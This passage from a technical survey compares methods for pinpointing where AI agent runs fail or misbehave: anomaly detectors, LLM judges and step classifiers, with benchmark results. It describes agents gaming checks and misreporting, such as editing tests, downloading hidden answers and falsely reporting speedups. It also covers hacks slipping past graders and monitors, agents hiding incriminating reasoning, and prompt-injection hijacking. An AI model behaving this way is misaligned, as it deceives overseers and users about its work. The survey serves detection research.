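OAT can then pick the three highest-scoring steps, or every step that scores higher than about 80% of the steps in held-out successful runs. Yeh and colleagues describe the method as fast enough for real-time use, but as designed it suits finished transcripts, because it needs the total number of steps and the curve through a step also depends on the steps after it.

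### OAT's results on failed runs

Yeh and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require several tools, and obtained 103 successful and 88 failed runs. They fitted OAT to about four fifths of the successful runs and used the rest to set the threshold. To test OAT outside this domain, they used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, each labeled with its decisive step. The runs are mostly by teams of agents built on GPT-4o.

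| Method | F1, MCP-Atlas | AUROC, MCP-Atlas | F1, Who&When | AUROC, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at random | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| One-class SVM | 0.411 | 0.569 | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | – | – |
| OAT, three highest steps | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
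| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |

The paper's headline gains, 20 points of F1 inside the training domain and 7 outside it, are over the two prompted models. Those models are weak baselines, since they did worse on MCP-Atlas than picking a step at random. OAT beat two methods that score each step alone by only one to two points of F1. These were a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data, and an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having normal runs to compare with, and little of it from the continuous path.

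The runs were also short, at about seven steps each, so three steps chosen at random would contain roughly 40% of the labelled errors, compared with 71% for OAT's top three. An AUROC of 0.629 is better than chance, but an auditor would still have a lot to read.

When OAT is used outside its training domain, it first adjusts the new runs' numbers so that their spread matches that of the training data. In the main test, Yeh and colleagues fitted this adjustment to the same unlabelled runs they then scored. OAT's results fell when they fitted it to other runs from the collection. They describe these lower results only as competitive with GPT-5's.

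OAT takes about 7 milliseconds per MCP-Atlas run, compared with 4 seconds for GPT-4o and 40 for GPT-5. The claimed speedup of 200 to 5,000 times excludes the time needed to extract the activations, on the grounds that the agent's own model computes them anyway. An auditor who starts from a saved transcript needs about another second per run on two high-end processors, which makes OAT only 4 to 35 times faster. An auditor who doesn't have the agent's model may be able to use another, since OAT lost only a little accuracy when it used activations from three other open models.

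Yeh and colleagues also tested how well OAT locates onsets. On Who&When, the earliest step above the threshold came before the labelled decisive step in 68% of runs and after it in 32%. They take this as evidence that OAT finds the onset about twice as often as later symptoms, but the figures don't support that. A flag before the decisive step is at best an early warning and may be a false alarm, and a rule that always flagged step 1 would do even better on this measure.

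The OAT case studies are more informative. In one run, the agent failed to look up the oldest hospital in the United States and invented an answer at step 7. OAT gave that step a high score and gave a lower one to the final answer, which inherited the error. In another run, a reasoning mistake at step 5 scored just below the threshold and the faulty code that followed at step 6 scored above it, so OAT placed the start of the problem one step late.

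### Shortlists for a language model

A one-class model can also reduce the number of steps a more capable model has to read. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that language-model judges tend to get worse at finding the failed step as transcripts get longer. Their filter, DuoTrace, therefore selects the most suspicious fifth of the steps and passes the judge only those and the steps that directly led to them or followed from them.

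DuoTrace arranges a run as a tree, in which each step branches from the step that called it. It describes a step by its text, agent and tool, by its relation to the task and by its relation to earlier steps. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to reconstruct these descriptions from successful runs. DuoTrace converts each step's error into standard deviations from the run's average, $Z_i$, and ranks steps by

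$$R_i = Z_i + \alpha \max(0,\ Z_i - Z_{\text{parent}}).$$

The second term raises the score of the step where a problem starts more than the scores of steps that inherit it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a step that scores 2.0 after a parent at 0.2 has an adjusted score of 2.9. If the next step inherits the error and scores 2.2, its adjusted score is only 2.3.

On Who&When, all six judging methods improved, by 7.7 percentage points on average.

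| Judge | Decisive step named, judge alone | With DuoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.3% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 31.5% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.6% | 37.0% |
| ECHO | 35.9% | 41.3% |
| CORRECT | 41.9% | 50.0% |

ECHO and CORRECT are more elaborate procedures that run on Qwen3.5-plus. On the longer runs, DuoTrace cut CORRECT's running time from 81 minutes to 33.

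DuoTrace's shortlist contained the decisive step in 177 of the 184 runs (96%), so the judge made nearly all the remaining errors. OAT's top three contained it in 45% of the same runs. The two shortlists differ in size, but the gap is wide enough to justify an independent comparison. The training data may explain part of the gap. DuoTrace was trained on extra runs that a language model had generated for tasks in software, web browsing and other areas. Without them, its shortlist contained 71% of the decisive steps in the longer runs instead of 91%.

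DuoTrace ranks steps within a run, so it produces a shortlist even when the run is flawless. OAT's top-three rule does too. An auditor therefore can't tell from either shortlist whether anything went wrong.

*Error Trace Regression*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a regression to the comparison with healthy runs. The regression uses a step's number and how unusual the step is to estimate the probability that the run will fail. Across household, question-answering and shopping tasks, the method identified the root-cause step with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on token probabilities and 0.23 for one that used only the final outcome. It also reduced the median error in position by 4.1 steps. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, so these results would be more informative alongside the share of sound steps flagged.

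### Unusual steps and wrong steps

OAT, DuoTrace and *Error Trace Regression* were all tested on task failure. For misbehavior, the immediate difficulty is that an unusual step is not necessarily wrong. An agent that finds a clever fix, or stops to ask the user a question, may differ more from the reference runs than one that quietly edits a test. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool that looks for behavior more common in one group of runs than in another, relies on a human reviewer to decide whether a difference is a hack or a legitimate change of strategy.

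The closest test on something other than failure used single answers rather than agent runs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' activations on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested the detectors on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

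A detector given both trusted examples and the unlabelled test questions averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors given only the trusted examples did somewhat worse. On Llama, many of the scores outside arithmetic were close to chance, and no detector worked across all models and subjects. The detectors also did better on most subjects when the data used only two fixed names, which suggests that they had partly been detecting the name. An agent detector could similarly flag a run because it involves an unfamiliar project or tool.

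More encouragingly, the detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, so they were not simply detecting wrong answers. An auditor needs this ability to catch an agent that reaches a correct result by a forbidden method.

For agents, the nearest evidence is Dubey's monitor, which also learned from healthy runs alone and missed most of the unsafe ones.

### Successful hacks in the reference set

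These methods assume clean training data, but *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) states that this assumption rarely holds in practice. Reward hacking violates it because a hack that fools the grader counts as a success and enters the reference set, so the model learns it as normal.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference steps are hacks. If the model estimates how common each kind of step is, its estimate becomes

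$$p_{\text{ref}}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{honest}}(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{hack}}(x),$$

and the anomaly score is $-\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. If honest agents never do anything like the hack, a clean reference set gives it an unlimited score. With contamination, it scores only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ above an ordinary step. That is 4.6 when 1% of the reference steps are hacks, 3.0 at 5% and 0.7 at 50%.

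A model that takes account of context judges an action by how often it occurs in similar situations. One test edit in a 40-step run is rare among all steps, but if half of the reference runs with a test that keeps failing end in an edit to that test, the model will treat the edit as expected.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested their detector on an image classifier with a planted trigger that made it give a wrong label. The detector makes small random changes to the classifier's weights and checks whether the classifier's response to a new image varies in step with its responses to trusted images. To measure the effect of contamination, they added images with a trigger to the trusted set.

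| Trusted set | AUROC, all trusted images | AUROC, best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Keenan and colleagues consider this a graceful decline. If the same holds for agents, a few hacks in the reference set would do limited damage, and they would mainly make other hacks of the same kind harder to detect. But the contamination in agent runs could be far above 5%.

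*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined customer-service runs by three models and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as misstating a policy or ignoring the customer's stated wishes. Most of these violations would not count as reward hacking. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected runs on 331 tasks whose graders accept hacks. Of the 7,200 rewarded runs, 3,632 were hacks, so choosing by reward alone would give a reference set that is about half hacks. The researchers had prompted the agents to look for hacks, so this is not a natural rate.

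Building the reference set only from successful runs can increase the share of hacks in it. Suppose 100 attempts at a hard task produce 5 honest solutions, 10 undetected hacks and 85 honest failures. Hacks are 10% of all attempts, but they would be two thirds of the 15 runs in the reference set.

The 85 honest failures would then be missing from the reference set, along with every message in which an agent admitted that it could not finish. A model fitted to the remaining runs might rate such an admission as more anomalous than a hack. One of OAT's case studies suggests this could happen. OAT missed the agent's reasoning error at step 1 but flagged its report at step 11 that it could not reach the file it needed.

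### Ways to clean the reference set

No published experiment appears to have trained a one-class model on agent runs already screened for reward hacking, so these remedies are supported mostly by argument.

The obvious safeguard is an independent grader with tests the agent can't read or edit. Jiang and colleagues paired visible tests with hidden ones in their collection of coding runs. Sound hidden tests would reject the time-zone function in the coding run and keep that run out of the reference set. They would still admit a run in which the agent tried a hack, gave up and then solved the task.

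A grader that checks only the final result would admit a run to the reference set of normal runs even if the agent got the correct result by cheating. In one task that *BenchShield* describes, agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. One agent built a method for matching the records, another downloaded the hidden answers, and both received the same reward. To keep cheating runs out of the reference set, a grader therefore has to check how the agent got its result.

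*BenchShield* uses records from the test environment to certify runs. It certifies a run only if the task has no known opening for a hack and the agent stayed within bounds. In its tests, it certified all 34 honest runs on sound tasks and none of the 60 deliberate hacks. But the 34 runs were executions of the tasks' reference solutions, so the result is weak evidence of how many ordinary agent runs would pass. *BenchShield* also certified none of the 50 honest runs on tasks with an opening. A reference set of certified runs would therefore contain fewer hacks but also a narrower range of honest behavior, so more honest runs would look unusual compared with it. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, or $500 to $1,000 for a reference set the size of OAT's.

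An auditor could also collect reference runs where hacking is unlikely, such as runs on Gomez's problems that have sound checkers. *Hodoscope* compares groups on the same principle, and it loses its advantage when a misbehavior is equally common in both groups.

Automatic cleaning looks less promising. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) describes an earlier strategy in which several one-class models repeatedly remove the most unusual examples and retrain on the rest. This could remove a rare hack, but it would miss a common one and probably discard some rare but honest work.

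A hacked run can still supply examples of normal behavior. In 314 hacked runs that *BenchShield*'s annotators studied, the median first hacking attempt came 60% of the way through, after legitimate work. DuoTrace already trains on partial runs, so an auditor could keep the steps before the hack and discard the rest. But someone would have to label the onset in each hacked reference run, and one-class models are meant to make that labeling unnecessary.

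## Language models asked to name the step

An auditor with no step labels and no clean reference set can still give the transcript to a capable language model and ask where the run went wrong. This method is the easiest to set up because the auditor can define the onset in the prompt in ordinary text. Researchers have tested it mostly on task failure, so except where noted, the results below are about finding the decisive step of a failed run.

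### Three ways to question a judge

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to use a language model to find the step that contains the mistake. In the first, the model reads the whole transcript and names the step in one answer. In the second, it reads one step at a time, checks each for a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. In the third, it chooses which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

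A judge that reads the whole transcript at once can use the ending as evidence, but it has to pick one step out of a long text. Checking one step at a time focuses its attention, but the search ends at the first false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it reaches an onset at step 6 in 77% of runs and an onset at step 100 in 0.6%.

Halving needs few questions, four for 16 steps and seven for 128. It assumes that the judge can tell which half holds the onset. If each answer is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the search over $n$ steps succeeds with probability

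$$q^{\log_2 n}.$$

For $q = 0.9$, that is 66% with 16 steps and 48% with 128.

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a program. At step 6 of 16, the agent makes the speed test skip the largest file, and at step 14 it reports a tenfold improvement. The false report is easier to notice than the edit, so the judge first chooses the later half of the transcript.

| Question | Steps shown | Judge's choice | Half that holds step 6 |
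|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 9–16 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 13–16 | Neither |
| 3 | 13–16 | 13–14 | Neither |
| 4 | 13–14 | 14 | Neither |

The last three choices are reasonable, since step 14 is the worst of the steps still shown to the judge. But the first answer excluded step 6, so the search ends eight steps late. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the success rate from 66% to 89% if the errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, though, because a conspicuous report will lead the judge to the same wrong answer each time.

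Programmers use the same kind of search to find the change that broke a program. It works for them because they can run the program at each midpoint and see whether it is already broken. The closest equivalent for a transcript is to show the judge steps 1 to 8 and ask whether the misbehavior has begun. That question has one right answer even when both halves contain something bad, but the judge cannot see evidence from later steps.

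### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When to test these strategies. Its failed runs come from 127 teams of agents working on questions that require web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, which produced 126 runs of at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs, of up to 130 steps each, come from Magentic-One, a team that Microsoft researchers designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. Each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, which they settled by discussion.

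The judge was GPT-4o. In half of the tests, it also received the correct answer to the agents' task. The table gives the share of runs in which it named the exact step.

| Strategy | Short runs, answer given | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer given | Long runs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole transcript | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
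| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

When the models weren't given the correct answer, every strategy did worse on short runs than picking a step at random. On long runs, the best strategy named the right step in about five runs, while guessing would get two or three. On the short runs, any judge also has to beat positional baselines, such as always naming the first step.

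The ranking changes if answers within five steps of the label count as correct. On the long runs, reading the whole transcript then succeeded 43% of the time, halving 36% and going step by step 34%. Reading the whole transcript also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per long run, compared with 35,000 for halving and 88,000 for going step by step.

Newer models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named the exact step in 52% of short runs and 36% of long ones, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 51% and 36%. Only 28 of the runs were long, so each one changes the long-run score by 3.6 points.

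### AgentRx and its log of violations

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a list of broken rules along with the transcript. Its inputs are the failed transcript, the technical description of each tool, and any written policy the agent had to follow. A language model writes some of the rules once, from the tool descriptions and the policy, and others at each step, from the task and the transcript so far.

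Each constraint has a guard, which determines when the constraint applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In one run, a shop's agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's figure. Ordinary code checks constraints like this one, and a language model checks those that need interpretation.

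The intermediate product is a log of violations,

$$V = \{(k, C, e) : \text{constraint } C \text{ applies at step } k \text{ and fails, with evidence } e\}.$$

The judge reads the log, the transcript and a checklist of nine failure types. It outputs a failure type and the critical step, which is the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. It can disregard a violation in the log if the violation looks harmless in context.

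Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Judge alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 75% is a relative improvement over an adapted Who&When prompt. Compared with the same judge without the added evidence, the gain is 2 to 13 percentage points. Even that range somewhat overstates the benefit, because the best setting differs between collections and the gain doesn't always come from the log. On the cloud incidents, for example, the checklist alone scored highest. A cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

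Constraints seem well suited to reward hacking when someone can state the rule. In the coding run, a constraint forbidding changes to tests, checked at every file edit, would be violated at step 9, with the edit as evidence. But the user never stated that rule, so the language model would have to infer it from the task. A constraint that compares the reported number of passing tests with the last test result would find no violation at step 12, because all 20 tests passed.

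### DeFA and the path of an error

An agent that misreads a number at step 5 may use it in a calculation at step 9 and report the result at step 12. All three steps look wrong, but only the misreading introduced the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the source of such an error from the later steps by mapping how each step uses earlier ones.

DeFA takes the task and the failed transcript as input. It first links tool requests to their results and delegated jobs to their execution. A language model then adds links wherever a step uses an earlier value, conclusion or instruction. For long runs, DeFA divides the transcript into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the others.

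Next, the model marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements. It traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected it. This produces a second, smaller graph of how the failure may have spread. A final judge reads this graph and the text of its steps. For each plausible source, it assesses whether a correct alternative was available and whether taking it would have made the task succeed. It then outputs the decisive step, the responsible agent, a failure type and an explanation.

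In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the count of shared films as five. The graph connected the three steps. The table included *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison left it out, so DeFA correctly named step 16.

Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on all 184 Who&When runs. These are the results for six of the eight, all using the model GLM-5.2.

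| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Halving | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe, which traces back from symptoms | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Much of DeFA's large lead in identifying the exact step comes from the links between steps. When the final judge was given the same steps without the second graph's links, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

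The simple prompt does much better in the other two columns. Its score rises by 29 points when an answer can be one step off, and it nearly matches DeFA when an answer can be up to three steps off. Deng and colleagues converted every method's answers to the benchmark's numbering before scoring them, so a numbering mistake probably doesn't explain this pattern. On runs like these, an auditor who plans to read the neighboring steps anyway gains little from using DeFA instead. But most of the runs have at most 10 steps, so three steps either way can cover most of a run. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's exact accuracy was 17.2%.

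On 300 text runs from a second benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA reached 80.3%, compared with 69.7% for the whole-transcript prompt. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives reliable labels, but an inserted error can also stand out from the surrounding text. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* that a ranker trained on labelled steps located 91% of the errors using little more than word and character patterns.

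*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also traces dependencies, but it first has the model write an account of how the task should have gone. The model does this without seeing the intermediate steps, so that it won't adopt the agent's mistaken assumptions. FALAT then labels the relation between suspect steps, for example whether the later one builds on the earlier one, corrects it or introduces a new error. It discards suspects whose effects never reach the final answer. Its best step accuracy was 46.0% on the short Who&When runs and 29.1% on the long ones.

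An independent account of the task could help against reward hacking, because an agent's justification for an edit may persuade a judge that reads it first. A dependency graph would also connect the edited test at step 9 of the coding run to the clean result at step 10 and the report at step 12. But the final question would have to change from which correction would have saved the task to where the agent first departed from what the user wanted. No published test of DeFA or FALAT uses that question.

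### Accuracy on longer runs

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures that arose naturally in coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. The runs average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the one that introduced the error. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 7.6% | 19.9% |
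| Step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Halving | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% |

The first five methods scored between 30% and 36% on Who&When with the same model. The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. Halving fell from about a third to 3.4%. With about seven questions, the formula gives that score for a judge that picks the right half only about 62% of the time.

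RCTA, the paper's own method, uses summaries to find suspicious steps and then retrieves their original text. It also retrieves the instruction the agent was following, to determine whether the agent made the error or inherited it. This takes more compute than a single prompt, but the improvement held in all five task collections.

Length also affects monitors that look for misbehavior, which miss more of it in very long transcripts than in short ones.

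### Risky steps in HINTBench

HINTBench is closer to misbehavior than the failure benchmarks are. In its unsafe runs, for example, an agent submits a bank transfer without confirming the recipient, or reports an email as sent after the tool returned an error. Models recognized unsafe runs much more reliably than they located the risky steps.

The strictest measure requires a model to locate each risky step to within three steps and identify which of 12 violation types it is. Wang and colleagues found that no model in the main test reached an F1 of 37, while trained people reached 73. Part of the difficulty is identifying the type, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 rises from 36 to 58 when the same answers are scored without it.

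That 58 is less impressive than it looks. Unsafe runs have about 2.3 risky steps and the average run has 24 steps, so if the risky steps were evenly spread, a random guess would land within three steps of a risky step about half the time.

Extra reasoning barely helped. With five broad violation types, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56 for location with no extended reasoning and 57 with the largest allowance, while its score for detecting unsafe runs fell from 79 to 75. More specific instructions helped some weaker models a lot. Qwen3-32B's location score rose from 37 to 51 when the prompt described the 12 types instead of the five broader ones. An auditor with a modest model would probably gain more from describing the suspected misbehavior in detail than from allowing more reasoning.

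### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A judge might fail because it never identifies the wrong step, or because it identifies the step but doesn't use that information in its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for evidence of the second in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran Who&When transcripts through each model and trained probes to recognize the decisive step from the activations at the end of each step.

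On the short runs, the probes identified the right step 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for each model's best prompt. On the long runs, the probes were right 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for each model's best prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The result shows that a classifier can extract information that the answers don't contain, but not that the models are withholding it.

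The comparison is also uneven, because only the probes were trained on labelled steps. A probe may have learned what labelled steps in this benchmark usually look like, which is easier than diagnosing a failure.

The second experiment partly addresses this objection. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Zheng and colleagues identified one group of heads that focused on the decisive step and another that strongly influenced the number in the answer. They took a vote among the first group and steered the second towards the winning step. This raised accuracy on short runs to between 22% and 38%, above the best prompt for every model. The signal was strong enough to improve the models' own answers, although the researchers still needed labels to choose the first group of heads.

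The finding may not apply to the models an auditor would use. With only a prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52% on short runs, higher than any of these probes.

### The judge's stated reason

Judges usually explain their choice, and a detailed explanation makes the answer more convincing than it should be. The explanation can be true and still describe the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around the file. AgentRx's evidence led the judge to choose step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent and it gave an unsupported answer. Both events happened, but long after the mistaken assumption that caused the failure.

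People also have trouble naming the step. *LongRCA Bench* required its annotators to support every label with evidence from the transcript, but when two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time. Their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time.

Rafi and colleagues warn that once a judge settles on a plausible step, its later reasoning may justify that step instead of testing it. FALAT therefore has the judge give reasons for and against each step within two positions of its answer. This can correct an answer that is one or two steps off, but not one that is 40 steps too late.

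A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text-based game. A simple classifier found the inserted error in every run, although it scored each step separately by its words and so could not have compared the agent's claims with earlier results. A judge could also name the right step without making that comparison, even if its explanation describes one.

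Xu and Gao then changed the transcripts to see what the judges relied on. In nearly every run, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error, so a judge could have found the error by picking the last step with reasoning. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3 didn't use this shortcut. When Xu and Gao added a neutral sentence to each later step, only one of the judges' 536 correct answers moved to the new end of the reasoning. But removing the agent's reasoning cut the judges' accuracy from 56–59% to 11–15%. This is a serious weakness for locating misbehavior, because an agent that conceals what it is doing may leave out the incriminating reasoning.

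An auditor can run a similar test on a single answer. If the judge names step 9 of the coding run and gives the agent's change to a test as the reason, the auditor can copy the transcript, replace step 9 with a harmless edit, adjust the later steps to match, and ask again. If the judge still names step 9, the changed test probably didn't determine its answer. If it names a different step, the changed test affected its answer, but the misbehavior could still have started at step 8.

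## Classifiers trained on labelled steps

An auditor with enough step labels can train a classifier on them instead of relying on a prompted judge's prior training. The two common designs both depend on every label before the onset being correct.

### Labelling steps and judging prefixes

A step classifier reads the whole transcript and labels every step as sound or bad. The first bad step is the estimated onset. A prefix classifier reads only the run so far, $x_1, \dots, x_i$, and decides whether it is still sound. An auditor applies it after every step, and the first rejection gives the onset. In the coding run, it should accept the first eight steps and reject the first nine. If $f_i$ is the label a step classifier gives to step $i$, and $g$ is the verdict of a prefix classifier, with 1 meaning bad, the two estimates are

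$$\min\{\,i : f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 1\,\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\{\,i : g(x_1, \dots, x_i) = 1\,\}.$$

Both take the first positive as the onset, so a single false alarm before the true onset makes the estimate too early, as it does for a judge that checks one step at a time. If a step classifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false flag before an onset at step 101 is 87%.

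Requiring two flagged steps in a row cuts this to about 4%, but the classifier then misses any misbehavior that lasts one step. A gentler rule charges for every change between sound and bad. If the classifier gives step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being bad, the auditor chooses the labels $s_i$ that maximize

$$\sum_i \log P(s_i) - \lambda \times (\text{number of changes}),$$

where $P(s_i)$ is $p_i$ for a bad label and $1 - p_i$ for a sound one. This is the idea behind hidden Markov models, which assume that a state tends to persist.

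Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities for the coding run.

| Step | 1–3 | 4 | 5–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being bad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Flagging every step with a probability above 0.5 puts the onset at step 4, the honest leap-year fix. With $\lambda = 1$, labelling step 4 bad gains $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ but incurs a penalty of 2, because the label has to change and change back. The rule therefore labels step 4 sound and puts the onset at step 9. It also keeps step 10, where the agent only runs the tests, in the bad stretch. An isolated step with a probability of 0.9 would gain 2.2, which exceeds the penalty, so the rule can still catch a brief hack if the classifier gives it a high enough probability.

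Requiring a rejection to persist is easier to justify for a prefix classifier. A prefix that contains an edited test still contains it one step later, so an auditor can wait for a second rejection and still date the onset to the first. Waiting delays detection by one step.

### DriftNet and hijacked agents

The most accurate published results for a step classifier come from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Prompt injection differs from both ordinary task failure and misbehavior that starts with the agent.

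In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small network to give each step one of four labels. An injection point is a step whose result contains an instruction that the agent later obeys. A hijacked step serves the attacker. A failed injection is a step with an instruction that the agent refuses. All other steps are benign.

The data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs with 71,024 labelled steps. Of these runs, 5,536 contain a successful attack and 1,500 a refused one. Another 1,500 are innocent but look suspicious, for example because a colleague asks the agent to forward a document to the company's own audit address. The other 4,000 are ordinary.

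DriftNet turns the text of each step into 768 numbers and adds four more that indicate whether the agent's action involved an email address or website outside the user's known contacts. The network then processes all the steps together, so later steps can affect the label of an earlier one. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it on 1,722 runs whose tasks were not in the training data. For comparison, they trained a simple baseline on six features of each whole run, such as the number of suspicious keywords.

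| Attack pattern | Attacked runs | Baseline caught | DriftNet caught | DriftNet named the exact injection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked until the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Hijacked, then recovered | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| One hijacked step after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| All | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

DriftNet also raised false alarms on only 14 (1.5%) of the 947 runs without a successful attack. None of those 14 runs were among the 218 refused attacks.

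The agent's first bad act comes at least one step after the injection that triggers it. DriftNet labelled the hijacked steps perfectly in 97.0% of attacked runs, so it correctly located that act at least that often.

A persistence rule that required two hijacked steps in a row would miss at least 38% of the attacked runs in the full collection, because only one step is hijacked in those runs.

### Why these attacks are easy to locate

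Llama 3.3 70B wrote each run in a single call, including the tool results and labels, from a recipe for that type of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe the resulting regularities in detail.

Step position is the most important shortcut for locating an onset. The injection comes at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 runs that stay hijacked until the end, and at step 2 in 2,397 of the 2,400 runs with the other two attack patterns. A baseline that always predicted step 3 would be right in about half of all attacked runs. If it were also given the attack pattern, it could choose between steps 2 and 3 and be right in 95% without using the text. DriftNet receives each step's position as an input, so it could have learned this shortcut.

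The wording also helps the classifier. Results that contain an injection average 189 characters, compared with 88 for all results, and 29% of them name an address at the same fictitious domain. Refusals stand out too, because the recipe called for two or three sentences of explanation and the agent's reasoning is usually much shorter. That may be why DriftNet labelled all 218 failed injections correctly.

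Even the names in a run can indicate whether it contains a successful attack. Because of how the generation jobs ran in parallel, most of the fictional users in four of the five subject areas appear in only one type of run. A lookup table using only the user's details could correctly predict whether a run contained a successful attack 86% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. This can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a run, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out, but the regular positions could.

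The baseline's poor results on the two subtler patterns show that these regularities don't make the task trivial. But the runs have only 3 to 11 steps, all come from one generator, and contain a foreign instruction in nearly the same place. By contrast, a reward hack often starts from something like a failing test, which honest runs also contain. Pinjari and Saint-Germain have not tested DriftNet on real agent traffic or on longer runs.

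A few of the labels also seem to be wrong. DriftNet missed 12 attacks, and in nine of them the labelled injection point contains no readable instruction.

### AgentForesight and less regular errors

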